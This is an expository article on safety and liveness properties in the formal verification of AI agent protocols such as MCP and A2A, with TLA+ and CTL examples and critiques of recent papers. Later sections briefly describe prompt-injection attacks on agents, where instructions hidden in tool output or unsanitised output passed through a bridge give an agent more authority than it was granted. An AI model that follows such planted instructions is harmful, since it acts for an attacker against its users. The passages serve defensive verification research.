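# Safety and liveness in the formal verification of AI agent protocols, and the fairness assumptions behind proofs of progress

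## Safety, liveness and a small agent protocol

Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive computer search to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. It has more recently been applied to agent protocols, the rules by which AI agents, the tools they call and the programs that host them exchange requests, results and delegated tasks. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step. Requirements on an agent protocol fall into two classes. A safety property requires that something never happen, such as a tool running without the user's permission. A liveness property requires that something eventually happen, such as every request getting an answer.

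Leslie Lamport introduced the terms safety and liveness in this sense in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). He was writing about programs made of several processes that run at once, whose steps can interleave in too many orders to test exhaustively. The same is true of agents, tool servers and the networks between them. Lamport observed that safety and liveness properties need quite different proof techniques. A safety proof does not need to assume that the system ever takes another step, whereas a liveness proof usually needs a fairness assumption, which is that the system does not put off certain steps for ever.

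### Agent protocols and model checking

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to servers that offer it tools, such as a database query or a weather service. In a short example from the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification on tool calls, the application sends a request with the number 2, the method name `tools/call`, the tool name `get_weather` and the argument "New York". The server sends back a response with the same number and a line of text giving the weather as 72°F and partly cloudy. Since the version of 28 July 2026, no session connects a request to earlier ones, as the release announcement by the Model Context Protocol (2026) explains. A single call can still proceed in several ways. The server may reply that it needs more input, such as the user's GitHub name, and the application then repeats the call under a new number with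 the input attached. The call may also fail, in which case the response carries an error.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for handing work from one agent to another. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, imagine a restaurant's manager agent that asks a supplier's agent to find an ingredient. The supplier's agent may take several turns and may propose a substitute, while the manager agent reads the restaurant's own inventory through MCP. A2A tracks longer jobs like this as tasks. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, lists the nine states a task can have. A task is active while submitted or working, and interrupted while it needs input or authentication. Completed, failed, cancelled and rejected are final states, and the ninth state is a technical placeholder. A client that sends a message to a task in a final state gets an error. The client sees only the task's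 identifier, its states and its output, not the remote agent's tools, memory or plans.

A completed task must never go back to working, which is a safety property. A submitted task must also eventually reach one of the four final states. This is a liveness property, and defining the list of states does not guarantee it.

A model checker is a program that tests such requirements on a model, a simplified description of a system. The model consists of the possible initial states and the steps that lead from one state to the next. TLC, the model checker used in the examples below, starts from the initial states, computes the successors of each state, and checks every new state it finds. *TLC Model Checker* describes this procedure in more detail. If a state breaks a requirement, TLC prints the steps that led there. TLC's input language is TLA+, which Lamport developed in the early 1990s to describe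 concurrent systems in ordinary mathematics plus a little temporal logic. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) recommends describing an algorithm as a state machine with four parts: a set of states, the permitted initial states, a relation between each state and its possible successors, and a formula for the steps that must eventually occur. The example below has only the first three for now.

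### The running example

A host, meaning the application that contains the language model, wants one answer from one tool server. The host is idle, waiting or done, and the link to the server is up or down. At the start the host is idle and the link is up. Four actions can change this:

- Ask moves the host from idle to waiting.
- Answer moves the host from waiting to done, and needs the link up.
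- Cut takes the link down.
- Restore brings it back up.

An action is *enabled* in a state if its conditions hold there. Ask does not need the link, so a host can start waiting while the server is unreachable.

The safety property is that the host never holds an answer it did not ask for. This depends on the past, which `host` and `link` don't record, so the model needs another variable, `asked`, which starts false and becomes true when Ask occurs. The whole protocol takes a dozen lines in TLA+. A prime marks a variable's value after the step, `/\` means "and", and `\/` means "or".

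```
VARIABLES host, link, asked
vars == <<host, link, asked>>

Init    == host = "idle" /\ link = "up" /\ asked = FALSE

Ask     == host = "idle" /\ host' = "waiting" /\ asked' = TRUE
           /\ UNCHANGED link
Answer  == host = "waiting" /\ link = "up" /\ host' = "done"
           /\ UNCHANGED <<link, asked>>
Cut     == link = "up" /\ link' = "down" /\ UNCHANGED <<host, asked>>
Restore == link = "down" /\ link' = "up" /\ UNCHANGED <<host, asked>>

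Next    == Ask \/ Answer \/ Cut \/ Restore
Spec    == Init /\ [][Next]_vars
```

The last line describes the behaviours of the protocol. A behaviour is an infinite sequence of states in which each state follows from the one before by a single action; a run that finishes repeats its last state for ever. Infinite sequences are a convenience, like the infinite set of whole numbers. Real systems do stop, as Lamport's tutorial *Safety versus Liveness* concedes: "Nothing runs forever". The subscript in `[Next]_vars` also permits steps that change nothing.

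Temporal operators turn statements about single states into statements about behaviours. "Always P", written □P, means that P is true in every state of the behaviour. "Eventually P", written ◇P, means that P is true in at least one. "P leads to Q", written P ↝ Q, means that whenever P is true, Q is true at that moment or later; it abbreviates □(P ⇒ ◇Q). The two requirements on the example are then

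- *no unasked answer*: □(host = done ⇒ asked)
- *waiting leads to done*: (host = waiting) ↝ (host = done)

The three variables have three, two and two possible values, which makes twelve combinations, but the protocol can reach only six of them because `asked` is true exactly when the host has left the idle state.

| Host | Link | Asked | Enabled actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | up | no | Ask, Cut |
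| idle | down | no | Ask, Restore |
| waiting | up | yes | Answer, Cut |
| waiting | down | yes | Restore |
| done | up | yes | Cut |
| done | down | yes | Restore |

*No unasked answer* holds in all six rows, because `asked` is true in the two where the host is done and the other four contain no answer. A condition that is true in every reachable state is an invariant, and for a model this small, checking each row of the table is a complete proof.

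When a model has too many states to list, a proof has to use induction. It must show that the condition holds initially and that every action that starts with the condition true leaves it true, two steps that Lamport used in 1977. The condition above fails the second step. It is true when the host is waiting, the link is up and `asked` is false, but Answer leads from that state to one where the condition is false. The protocol never reaches the first state, but the induction step still has to cover it. The proof therefore needs a stronger condition, that `asked` is true whenever the host is not idle. Ask establishes this, no other action makes it false, and *no unasked answer* follows from it. Lamport calls a condition that passes both steps an inductive invariant, and regards finding it as the way to understand why an algorithm is correct.

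*Waiting leads to done* fails because nothing in `Spec` requires a step to happen. The host can ask, and the state (waiting, up) can then repeat forever, with Answer always enabled but never occurring. Requiring that some step always eventually happen would exclude this behaviour, but the property would still fail, because the host can ask and the link can then go down and up forever. A model checker reports such counterexamples as a lasso, a finite path that runs into a cycle. The two standard fairness assumptions treat the second behaviour differently, because weak fairness requires an action to occur eventually if it stays enabled, while strong fairness also requires this if the action is enabled again and again.

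None of this affects the safety result. In his 1977 paper, Lamport allowed executions in which the same process moves every time, and noted that only a liveness proof has to exclude them. In the example, safety still holds if the host never gets a turn, because the host then never gets a wrong answer.

### The formal definitions

"Something bad never happens" and "something good eventually happens" are good enough for conversation, but they leave doubtful cases. By Lamport's account he made the definition of safety rigorous in 1984, and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider did the same for liveness a year later. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property simply as a set of behaviours, and a system has the property if all of its behaviours belong to the set. Let σ and β stand for infinite sequences of states and α for a finite one, and let σᵢ be the first i states of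 σ. Then:

- P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is an i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is a β such that αβ is in P.

A violation of safety therefore happens at an identifiable point, and nothing that follows can repair it. If the host in the example were ever done without having asked, the run up to that state would be enough to show the violation. With liveness, every finite run can still be extended to satisfy the property. However long the host has waited, appending states in which it is done gives a run that satisfies *waiting leads to done*, so an observer who has watched it wait for a year has not seen a violation.

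The continuation β can be any sequence of states, including one the protocol cannot produce. The definition classifies the requirement, and whether a given protocol meets it is a separate question.

Some requirements that sound like liveness are safety properties. "The host gets an answer within five steps of asking" is a safety property because five steps without an answer definitely violate it. The good thing in a liveness property need not be a single event. Alpern and Schneider give the example of a process that makes progress infinitely often, a requirement that is not completed at any one moment.

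Invariants are the most common safety properties, but not the only ones. *Temporal Properties*, on the tutorial site Learn TLA+, describes a system with two servers, at least one of which must stay online for the whole run. In the violating run, both servers are online, then only the second, then both again, then only the first. Every state has a server online, but by the fourth state each server has been down once, which violates the requirement. Adding a variable that records which servers have ever gone down turns the requirement into an invariant. Lamport notes that extra variables can do this for any safety property, and the variable `asked` does it in the running example.

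### Every property has a safety part and a liveness part

Many natural requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider's main theorem is that each of them is the conjunction of one safety property and one liveness property. They prove it with topology, treating safety properties as the closed sets of behaviours and liveness properties as the dense sets. The same argument can be made without topology.

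Let P be any property, and let C be the set of behaviours whose every finite beginning has some continuation in P. C contains P. It is also a safety property, because a behaviour outside C has a finite beginning with no continuation in P, so every behaviour with that beginning is outside C. Let L be the set of all behaviours except those in C but not in P. Every behaviour in P is in both C and L, and every behaviour in both is in P, so P is the conjunction of C and L.

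It remains to show that L is a liveness property, which means that every finite run α has a continuation in L. If α has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If α has no continuation in P, then every continuation of α is outside C, and so is in L, because L contains everything outside C.

"The host waits until it is answered" illustrates the theorem. From the moment of asking, this property P requires that the host is eventually done and is waiting in every state before that. C requires that the host never stops waiting except by being done. A host that waits for ever satisfies C, because any finite stretch of waiting could still end with the host done. Behaviours in which the host waits for ever are the only ones in C but not in P, so L excludes only these. Alpern and Schneider split "until" slightly differently, taking "the host is eventually done" as the liveness part. This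 condition is stronger than L but gives the same property when combined with C, so the decomposition is not unique.

In the running example, the safety part holds because Answer is the only action that takes the host out of waiting. The liveness part fails for the reasons given above. Splitting the requirement also exposes a design decision about timeouts. The draft tools page of the Model Context Protocol advises clients to set timeouts for tool calls, but a host that sensibly gives up after a timeout and returns to idle violates the safety part. The requirement should have been that the host waits until it has an answer *or* a declared failure.

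Separating safety from liveness is useful mainly because they need different proofs. The theorem alone does not justify the split, because Alpern and Schneider also prove that, when a system has more than one state, every property is the conjunction of two liveness properties, and that decomposition has little use. A safety proof needs an invariant, while a liveness proof needs a well-foundedness argument, in which some quantity decreases as the system moves towards its goal and cannot decrease for ever. In the example, the obvious quantity is the number of steps the host still has to take: two when idle, one when waiting and none when done. Ask and Answer reduce it. Cut and Restore leave it unchanged and can go on for ever, so the proof cannot be completed without an assumption guaranteeing that Answer eventually happens.

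### Deadlock, livelock and starvation

These three words name different failures, and a model checker finds them in different ways, although people use them loosely for a system that has stopped being useful.

A deadlock is a state in which no step is possible. The running example has none because Cut or Restore is enabled in every state, as the last column of its table shows. Without Restore, the system would deadlock when a host was waiting with the link down. Deadlock is a failure of progress, but Alpern and Schneider list freedom from deadlock among the safety properties. It is a safety property because a deadlock is reached by a finite run and no later step can undo it. TLC can therefore look for deadlocks while it explores the states, without fairness assumptions or analysis of infinite behaviours.

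The check also flags a run that has finished its work, because that run has no next step either. In the version without Restore, TLC would report the state (done, down) as well as (waiting, down), so the modeller has to specify which endings are intended.

In a livelock, steps continue but achieve nothing. With the flickering link, for example, the host waits while the link keeps going down and coming back, so there is always a next step. Whenever the link is up, that step could be Answer, so no finite part of the run proves that anything is wrong. Freedom from livelock is therefore a liveness property.

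Starvation means that one participant waits forever while others proceed. It requires a second host. Suppose this host shares the tool server and returns to idle after each answer, ready to ask again. The server may keep answering it and never answer the first host. The system is not stuck, and overall measures such as answers per minute look good. In this run, the requirement "some waiting host is eventually answered" holds, but "every waiting host is eventually answered" fails, so a proof of progress rules out starvation only if it proves the second requirement. Alpern and Schneider classify freedom from starvation as a liveness property.

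### A protocol that does nothing useful

If we delete Answer from the example, the host can still ask and the link can still go up and down, but no answer ever arrives. Four reachable states are left, with the host idle or waiting and the link up or down. *No unasked answer* holds in all four, now trivially, because the host never holds an answer. The deadlock check also passes, because the link can always switch.

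Deleting an action from the protocol preserves every safety property stated as a fixed condition on behaviours. The deletion adds no new runs, so if a bad event occurs in no run of the full protocol, it occurs in no run of the reduced one. Similarly, a tool server that refuses every call, or a gateway that drops every message, satisfies "no tool runs without permission". A protocol can therefore satisfy a long list of verified safety properties without ever completing a request.

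Deadlock freedom is a partial exception, because whether any action is enabled depends on which actions the model includes. If Cut and Restore are removed along with Answer, TLC reports a deadlock as soon as the host is waiting. If only Answer is removed, TLC reports no deadlock, although the link going up and down brings the host no closer to an answer. Most models of agent protocols contain similar actions, such as a network failing and recovering or a user sending another message, and a deadlock check passes as long as one of them is possible, even if the protocol can make no progress.

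*Waiting leads to done* distinguishes the two protocols, but only under fairness assumptions. Without them, it fails in the full protocol because the link may stay down forever, or because Answer may be postponed forever even though the link keeps coming back. Suitable fairness assumptions about both Restore and Answer make it true. An assumption about Answer alone is not enough, because Answer is never enabled while the link is down. In the reduced protocol, no fairness assumption about the remaining actions can make it true, because none of them moves the host to done.

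## Writing down what an agent protocol must avoid and what it must achieve

Requirements usually start as sentences, but a model checker needs formulas. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing agent behaviour, and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, kept the original meaning. PDDL is not a temporal logic, but temporal formulas carry the same risk, because a model checker will check any well-formed formula, even one that does not match the intended requirement.

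Templates prevent some errors in writing formulas. In *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), four language models translated 97 user requests directly into temporal formulas. For 12 of the requests, the weakest model produced formulas that were all well-formed and used only known names. The best model did so for 96. When the model instead filled in one of ten templates, such as "*a* requires eventual *b*", and ordinary code wrote the formula, all 97 requests met this standard. Well-formed formulas can still be wrong, however, and the actions these formulas required matched the known solution exactly for 85 of the 97 requests.

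*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) lists thirty such formulas for systems that use both MCP and A2A. Several of the formulas do not match the sentences next to them, and these mismatches are typical of the errors in this kind of work.

### The host agent and its sub-tasks

Allegrini and colleagues use two models. One, the host agent model, describes the program that takes a user's request and returns a reply. Its core, which contains the language model, works out what the user wants and asks for clarification if needed. A registry lists the available agents and tools. An orchestrator runs a plan, which is a graph of sub-tasks with no cycles. An arrow from one sub-task to another means the second must wait until the first completes. A communication layer sends out the sub-tasks and brings back the results.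 In their example, a user asks for a budget and a $1,000 investment. A data agent gathers market data, a planning agent calculates the risk, and a transaction agent invests the money through a bank's tool.

In the task lifecycle model, a sub-task can be in any of eleven states. It is created, waits for any sub-tasks it depends on, and becomes ready. If an outside agent or tool will do the work, the sub-task is dispatched before it moves to in progress. It is then either completed or failed. After a failure, the host may schedule a retry or select a fallback, meaning a substitute agent or tool. If no retry or fallback remains, the sub-task ends in error. The user or an outside agent can also cancel it at various points.

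Sixteen properties concern the host agent (HP1 to HP16) and fourteen the sub-task (TL1 to TL14). Their notation is computation tree logic, or CTL. The possible futures of a state form a tree, and CTL formulas specify whether something happens on all branches or only on some:

- AG p: p is true in every state on every branch.
- AF p: every branch eventually reaches a state where p is true.
- EF p: at least one branch does.
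- AX p: p is true in every possible next state.

AG p is equivalent to □p in the earlier notation, and AG(p → AF q) to p ↝ q. EF has no equivalent there.

### Four of the formulas

| Property | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| HP1 | Every request eventually gets a response | AG(request → AF response) |
| HP9 | The host invokes only validated agents and tools | AG(invoke(e) → validated(e)) |
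| TL1 | Every sub-task eventually terminates | AG(state = created → AF state ∈ {completed, error, cancelled}) |
| TL8 | A sub-task completes only from "in progress" | AG(state = completed → previous state = in progress) |

HP1 is a liveness property with the same form as *waiting leads to done*, but it does not tie a response to a particular request. If a user sends two requests and the host then responds once, the formula is true because that response comes after both requests. MCP numbers its calls, and a formula can number requests and responses in the same way: for every n, AG(request(n) → AF response(n)).

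HP9 is an invariant, so a single bad call violates it. Allegrini and colleagues assume a correct validation module, which checks an agent's or tool's data formats and behaviour. A proof of HP9 would therefore establish that the host never skips the check, but not that the check catches a malicious tool or that a tool remains harmless after passing.

TL1 is a liveness property, and a weak one, because a host that cancels every sub-task on creation satisfies it.

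TL8 looks like the simplest of the four, but it is wrong if read literally. A finished run repeats its last state. One step after a sub-task completes, it is still completed, and its previous state is now "completed" rather than "in progress", so the formula is false. Allegrini and colleagues presumably mean the last *different* state. A formula about the moment of entry avoids the problem:

AG(state ∉ {in progress, completed} → AX state ≠ completed)

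TL7 and TL10, which restrict how a sub-task enters the dispatching and retry scheduled states, have the same defect. The list also lacks a property that makes completed permanent, as TL9 and TL11 do for error and cancelled. The repaired TL8 would allow a completed sub-task to resume, which A2A forbids for its own tasks.

### Requirements on other people's servers

Allegrini and colleagues list two properties under fairness:

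- HP13: AG(A2A call → AF A2A response)
- HP14: AG(MCP call → AF MCP response)

They describe fairness as an assumption that keeps the host from waiting forever on an unresponsive party. But the two fairness formulas have the same form as HP1, and a model checker given all sixteen formulas would try to prove these two as well. It would report a failure in any model where a server can stay silent.

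Fairness can have either role, as van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018), in *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, explain. In a specification it is an instruction to the implementer, who has to make sure that only fair runs occur. In the verification of an existing system it is an assumption, and the result is a conditional guarantee, which is void if the system does not behave fairly. Someone who builds a host cannot implement fairness in a stranger's server, so HP13 and HP14 only make sense as assumptions. In the linear notation, with "call" and "response" covering both protocols, the claim to prove is

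□(call ⇒ ◇response) ⇒ □(request ⇒ ◇reply)

where "reply" is the host's response to the user. This applies to each run separately: in every run where the calls get responses, the requests get replies.

Joining the CTL formulas with an arrow does not have this effect. AG(call → AF response) is true only if calls get responses on *every* branch. If a server never responds to a call on one branch, the left side is false, so the whole implication is true, even for a host that ignores all its users. This is why CTL model checkers take fairness assumptions as separate declarations. The first version of the paper included such declarations, for example `FAIRNESS(Agent_RPC_Calls)`, although that one refers to the calls and not the responses.

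HP14 has a second problem. In words, it requires calls to MCP servers to "eventually succeed", but its formula requires only a response, and an MCP response can carry an error. The paper's general description of fairness is weaker still, since it also accepts a failure condition such as a timeout. The host's developer can guarantee only this weakest requirement, because the host can produce a timeout by itself, but only the server can send a response or make a call succeed.

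### Possible and inevitable

HP15 is worded as "It is always possible to reach a state in which the Host Agent replies", and its formula is EF(reply). A CTL formula on its own applies to the initial state, so this one means only that some run from the start contains a reply. It remains true even if the host's first wrong move makes every later reply impossible. The formula for "always possible" is AG EF(reply), which means that a reply can be reached from every reachable state.

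Even that is weaker than inevitability, as the request protocol from the previous section shows. No fairness is assumed here.

| Protocol | EF(done) | AG EF(done) | AG(waiting → AF done) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four actions | true | true | false |
| Without Restore | true | false | false |
| Without Answer | false | false | false |

Without Restore, the host can get an answer if the link stays up, so EF(done) is true. If the link goes down before the host gets an answer, the host can never get one, so AG EF(done) is false. With all four actions, an answer is possible from every state, but the host may still wait forever while the link goes up and down.

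A possibility property is neither a safety nor a liveness property, because no single behaviour can violate it. A run without an answer does not refute EF(done), since another run may produce one. The newsletter Computer Things treats possibility as a third class for this reason and notes that "always possible" cannot be built from "always" and "eventually".

In *Proving Possibility Properties*, Lamport asks whether such properties are worth proving, since it is of little use to know that a letter *might* appear on the screen after a keystroke. In a later note on the paper, he answers that they are sanity checks on the model. If a model of a cash machine has no run in which the user presses a button, the model is wrong. HP15 is useful in the same way, since it would expose a host model that omits the reply.

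Sometimes the user wants an action to be possible, or something close to that, rather than inevitable. Nikolaou and colleagues consider a request to look through recent bank transactions and change the password if something seems suspicious. The change must not be inevitable, so their system produces AG(check → EF change). However, their translation of a plan into a model drops the conditions of its if-statements, and the model does not represent whether anything is suspicious. A plan that changed the password only when nothing was wrong would therefore also satisfy the formula.

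In a finite model, if a reply always remains possible, a strong enough fairness assumption guarantees that one eventually occurs. Suppose AG EF(reply) holds, meaning that a reply can be reached from every reachable state, and that a run takes infinitely often every transition that is available infinitely often. Because there are only finitely many states, an infinite run must visit some state infinitely often. It therefore takes each transition out of that state infinitely often, so it also visits the successor states infinitely often, and then their successors. Since a reply can be reached from the first of these states, the run eventually reaches one. *Justness* (2019) similarly describes fairness in general as the postulate that what can happen often enough will happen. How plausible this is depends on the transition.

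### The retry cycle

A sub-task can go through these states forever:

failed → retry scheduled → dispatching → in progress → failed

TL12 and TL13 permit the first step of the cycle, TL14 prescribes the second, TL4 requires that the third eventually happen, and the fourth is an ordinary failure. A run that passes through created, ready, dispatching and in progress and then enters this cycle never reaches completed, error or cancelled, so it violates TL1 but none of the other thirteen lifecycle properties.

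Allegrini and colleagues write of retries being exhausted, but their formulas contain only a condition that the retry policy permits another attempt, and nothing requires that condition to ever become false. Under the fairness assumption above, TL1 would hold, because completion is possible each time the sub-task is in progress. But we would also be assuming that a tool that has failed a thousand times must eventually work, which is false if the host keeps sending an invalid argument.

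A limit on retries is better, but it does not cover a second cycle, in which a failed sub-task can go to fallback selected (TL13) and then straight back to failed (TL3). Let *f* be the number of fallbacks left and *r* the number of retries left. A retry reduces *r*. A fallback reduces *f*, and may reset *r* to its maximum for the new tool. If we compare (*f*, *r*) first by *f* and then by *r*, every recovery makes the pair smaller, so recoveries cannot go on forever. TL1 then follows if every attempt ends, but a server that never answers can keep an attempt from ending.

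TL14 also needs a repair because it requires dispatching in the next state, which rules out a delay before the retry or cancellation by the user.

### When a failed sub-task silences the host

Some errors only appear when properties are combined. HP10 allows the host to invoke a sub-task only after all the sub-tasks it depends on have completed. HP11 allows a response to the user only after the host has invoked every sub-task in the plan. In the investment example, suppose the data agent fails permanently. HP10 then prevents the host from invoking the planning agent, and HP11 prevents it from responding, so the user doesn't get even an error message, which violates HP1. The host could avoid this by replacing the plan with one that leaves out the failed part, but none of the properties requires it to.

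HP10 and HP11 are both reasonable safety properties, and a host that stops after the failure satisfies both. The conflict appears only when the liveness property is also required. The fix is probably to change HP11 so that it allows a response once every sub-task has either been invoked or can no longer be invoked.

### What was specified and what was checked

Allegrini and colleagues specified their properties but did not check them. They report no model-checking run, counterexample or proof, and they leave deriving models from code and checking those models to future work. Their case study is titled "Verification of Architectural Controls Against Adversarial Behavior", but it does not model an attacker. It assigns properties to four parts of the host as defences. HP2 and HP12 are meant to protect the core against prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the agent reads), HP9 to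 keep out untrusted tools, HP10 to contain failures, and HP13 and HP14 to secure availability.

The first assignment is doubtful even in theory. HP2 requires the host to eventually settle on an intent for each request, and HP12 requires each request to lead to planning or clarification. A host that settles on the attacker's intent and plans accordingly satisfies both. If HP13 and HP14 are assumptions, they cannot establish availability under attack either.

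Nikolaou and colleagues built a system that checks formulas of this kind before an agent calls any tool. It extends CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection from Google DeepMind in which a language model writes its plan as a short Python program. The system translates the program into a finite model and checks it with the model checker nuXmv. One test used a plan of eight tool calls for handling a security alert and seven formulas, including AF(isolate the host). The researchers wrote a faulty plan by hand for each formula. nuXmv rejected all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL's own checks caught one. They chose the formulas to go beyond CaMeL, so the result doesn't measure how often real agents make such mistakes.

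These liveness results are also narrower than HP1. The model treats tools as black boxes, so AF(isolate the host) shows that the plan eventually makes the call, not that the host ends up isolated. Every call in the plan is inevitable because the eight calls contain no loop. The translation allows a loop to repeat without limit, so "the plan eventually finishes" would fail for a plan with a loop unless the checker used a fairness assumption.

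In *The importance of liveness properties (with TLA+ Part 1)*, Vanlightly checks a protocol in which computers send each other reports of which members of their group are alive. TLC found no problem with two computers, but with more it found cycles in which two of them kept sending a third contradictory reports about whether a fourth was alive. Vanlightly ended the cycle by giving reports of death precedence over reports of life. TLC then found that once a computer was wrongly reported dead, the others could never go back to treating it as alive.

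### Sorting a requirement

It is best to classify each requirement before choosing a formula, starting with a search for a finite run that violates it. If every violation can be seen in a finite run, the requirement is a safety property, and if violations appear only in infinite runs, it is a liveness property. A requirement with both kinds of violation needs to be split into a safety property and a liveness property. If no single run, finite or infinite, could violate the requirement, it is a claim about what is possible.

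For a liveness property, one must then list everyone who has to act. *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2019) separates transitions a system can make by itself from those that also need its environment to take part. Only the first kind can be expected to happen without a further assumption. In HP1 the environment includes the user, because the host may ask for clarification and the user may never reply.

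The last thing to settle is whether the requirement means success or mere termination.

| Property | Finite violation | Who must act | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP1 | none | host, agents and servers it calls, sometimes the user | any response, including an error |
| HP9 | a call to an unvalidated tool | nobody | – |
| TL1 | none | host and whoever does the sub-task | termination |
| TL8 | completion from another state | nobody | – |
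| HP14 | none | the MCP server | success in the wording, any response in the formula |

Nikolaou and colleagues give a policy that is harder to classify. An agent handling security alerts must have an incident ticket at every step, and must resolve the ticket or escalate it to a response team before finishing. They call this a liveness property, but as worded it is a safety property, because any violation appears within a finite run, when the agent either takes a step without a ticket or finishes without resolving or escalating it. An agent that always has a ticket but runs forever without resolving or escalating it would satisfy the policy. The formula they check for the second half, AG(create ticket → AF(resolve or escalate)), is a liveness property and rules that agent out. The difference does not matter for their eight-call plan, which always finishes, but it would matter for an agent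 with unlimited retries. The agent can escalate without anyone's help, so the formula does not depend on the response team, but it also holds if the team never opens the ticket.

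## Why most verification stops at safety

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks five agent protocols against eleven kinds of security requirement. All eleven are invariants, so none is like HP1, which requires a response to every request. Most formal work on agent protocols has the same gap, as does much of the older work on distributed systems. There are several reasons for this, though some apply less well to agent protocols than to the systems where they arose.

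### Eleven invariants for five protocols

The study covers three protocols besides MCP and A2A. The Agent Network Protocol is built around verified identities, the Agent Communication Protocol manages the life cycle of agents, and the Agent Client Protocol lets code editors work with coding agents.

The AgentThread framework turns a protocol's documentation into a TLA+ model. People collect the documents. Software then helps extract the sentences that constrain behaviour, and records whom each sentence binds and whether its wording is "must", "should" or "may". Other records describe who acts at each step of the protocol, under what conditions, and what changes. A compiler translates these records into TLA+. If a sentence has two plausible readings, the model includes both, and TLC explores each.

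Every step in the model has one of three labels. Protocol actions are steps the documents permit. Environment actions are outside events without ill intent, such as a token expiring. Adversary actions are steps an attacker chooses, such as hiding an instruction in a web page that a tool will return to the agent.

TLC checks each invariant in a separate run because a run stops at the first violation. When real software could follow the steps to a violation, AgentThread replays them against the SDK, the library developers use to implement the protocol.

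One invariant requires the capabilities that agent A delegates to agent B to be a subset of those A originally held. TLC found a run of the A2A model in which one agent delegates a capability and an adversary action then passes it on beyond the original grant. A2A's documents set no limit on this, so Zheng and colleagues class the result as a gap in the design. They reserve "violation" for breaches of a "must". MCP's specification requires servers to sanitise tool outputs, but five malicious payloads passed through the reference SDK unchanged, so this counts as a violation.

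Eleven checks on five protocols make 55 combinations.

| Result | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Failed in the specification, confirmed by tests | 12 |
| Failed in the specification only | 23 |
| Passed | 10 |
| Not applicable or not checked | 10 |

The first two rows are the study's 35 specification-level findings. No protocol passed every check that applied to it. The researchers also ran 80 implementation tests. Most were of the five SDKs, and the rest were of combinations of protocols and three of MCP's reference servers.

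They also built eight models in which a bridge program passes data between two protocols or two copies of the same one. These models had to satisfy 43 security obligations, and TLC found counterexamples to 30. In one, unsanitised output from an MCP tool reaches a bridge to A2A, and the bridge then causes an A2A agent to receive more authority than it was originally granted. Neither protocol's log records the full sequence of events, and someone who checked MCP and A2A separately would have missed the problem. The researchers selected the obligations because composition might break them, so the failure rate of 30 out of 43 doesn't estimate how often deployed systems fail.

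None of this work verifies whether a tool call ever gets a response, or whether a submitted A2A task ever reaches a final state. If we deleted the server's response from the MCP model, every check that now passes would still pass, for the same reason that a protocol that does nothing satisfies its safety properties.

### Invariants that stand in for progress

An earlier and smaller version of the study gives some of the formulas. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, formalise two of their eleven principles roughly as follows:

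- *audit completeness*: □(audit records ≥ messages)
- *credential integrity*: □(session closed ⇒ credential revoked)

The requirements behind these formulas are worded as actions. Every operation must produce a log entry, and credentials must be revoked when a session closes. But the formulas are invariants, so they allow no delay. If a server closes a session and revokes its credential in the next step, the state in between violates the second formula. Many developers probably intend the liveness property (session closed) ↝ (credential revoked).

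The difference between safety and liveness affects how to read a failed check. For MCP, TLC found a run in which a session opens and closes and, as Zheng and colleagues put it, the credential is never revoked. Because the run is finite, it shows only that the credential is still valid when the session has closed. The claim that it is never revoked rests on MCP's documents, which recommend limits on a token's lifetime but specify no revocation. The same invariant would also fail for a protocol that revokes credentials one step late.

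Replacing the invariant with the liveness formula would not have helped, because AgentRFC's models could not have satisfied it. Zheng and Zhang give the form of their specifications as `Init ∧ □[Next]_vars`, which is also the form of `Spec` in the running example. This form has no fairness condition, so a behaviour may stop in any state, and the specification cannot guarantee progress that requires another step. A claim P ↝ Q therefore holds only if Q is already true in every reachable state where P is true.

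The later study's bounds also suit safety checking. Its models allow at most 12 operations, which is enough to find a violation if the shortest route to a bad state fits within that limit. Any safety violation that TLC finds is a real violation in the model. Checking liveness under the same limit would produce false alarms, because a request sent as the twelfth operation could never receive an answer.

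### A proof that leaves progress for later

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) proves, without bounded search, that an agent system preserves its invariants in every execution, however long. In its architecture, Agentic Redux, agents cannot change shared data themselves. Each agent sees part of the data and proposes changes to a central program, the meta-agent, which makes a change only if the result satisfies all the invariants.

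Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. The budget covers either purchase alone. Agents that act independently can make both purchases and overspend, whereas the meta-agent approves the first proposal it considers and rejects the second.

In outline, the proof is the two-step induction described earlier. The initial state satisfies the invariants, and so does every state the meta-agent commits, because it checks each state before committing it. The theorem holds for any schedule and any sequence of language-model outputs, including outputs an attacker has written. It also holds for a meta-agent that rejects everything. Sterling limits the paper to safety and leaves liveness to a follow-up, listed as in preparation.

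One of Sterling's applications, the disclosure of security flaws, illustrates what this omits. An organisation that has found a flaw can publish a commitment hash, a kind of fingerprint of its report, and reveal the report later to prove that it had the report when it published the hash. The invariants require that each hash belong to exactly one report and that nobody resolve the same hash twice. Sterling defers the obligation to resolve every hash eventually. Other invariants forbid publishing the details before a patch is out or an embargo has expired. None of the nine invariants requires anyone to publish the details afterwards, so an organisation that kept every flaw secret would satisfy them all.

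Some decisions go to a person. The proofs assume that all activity stops until that person decides, so that the decision fits the current state. If the person never answers, the invariants still hold, but the system never moves again. A liveness proof would have to assume that the person eventually answers.

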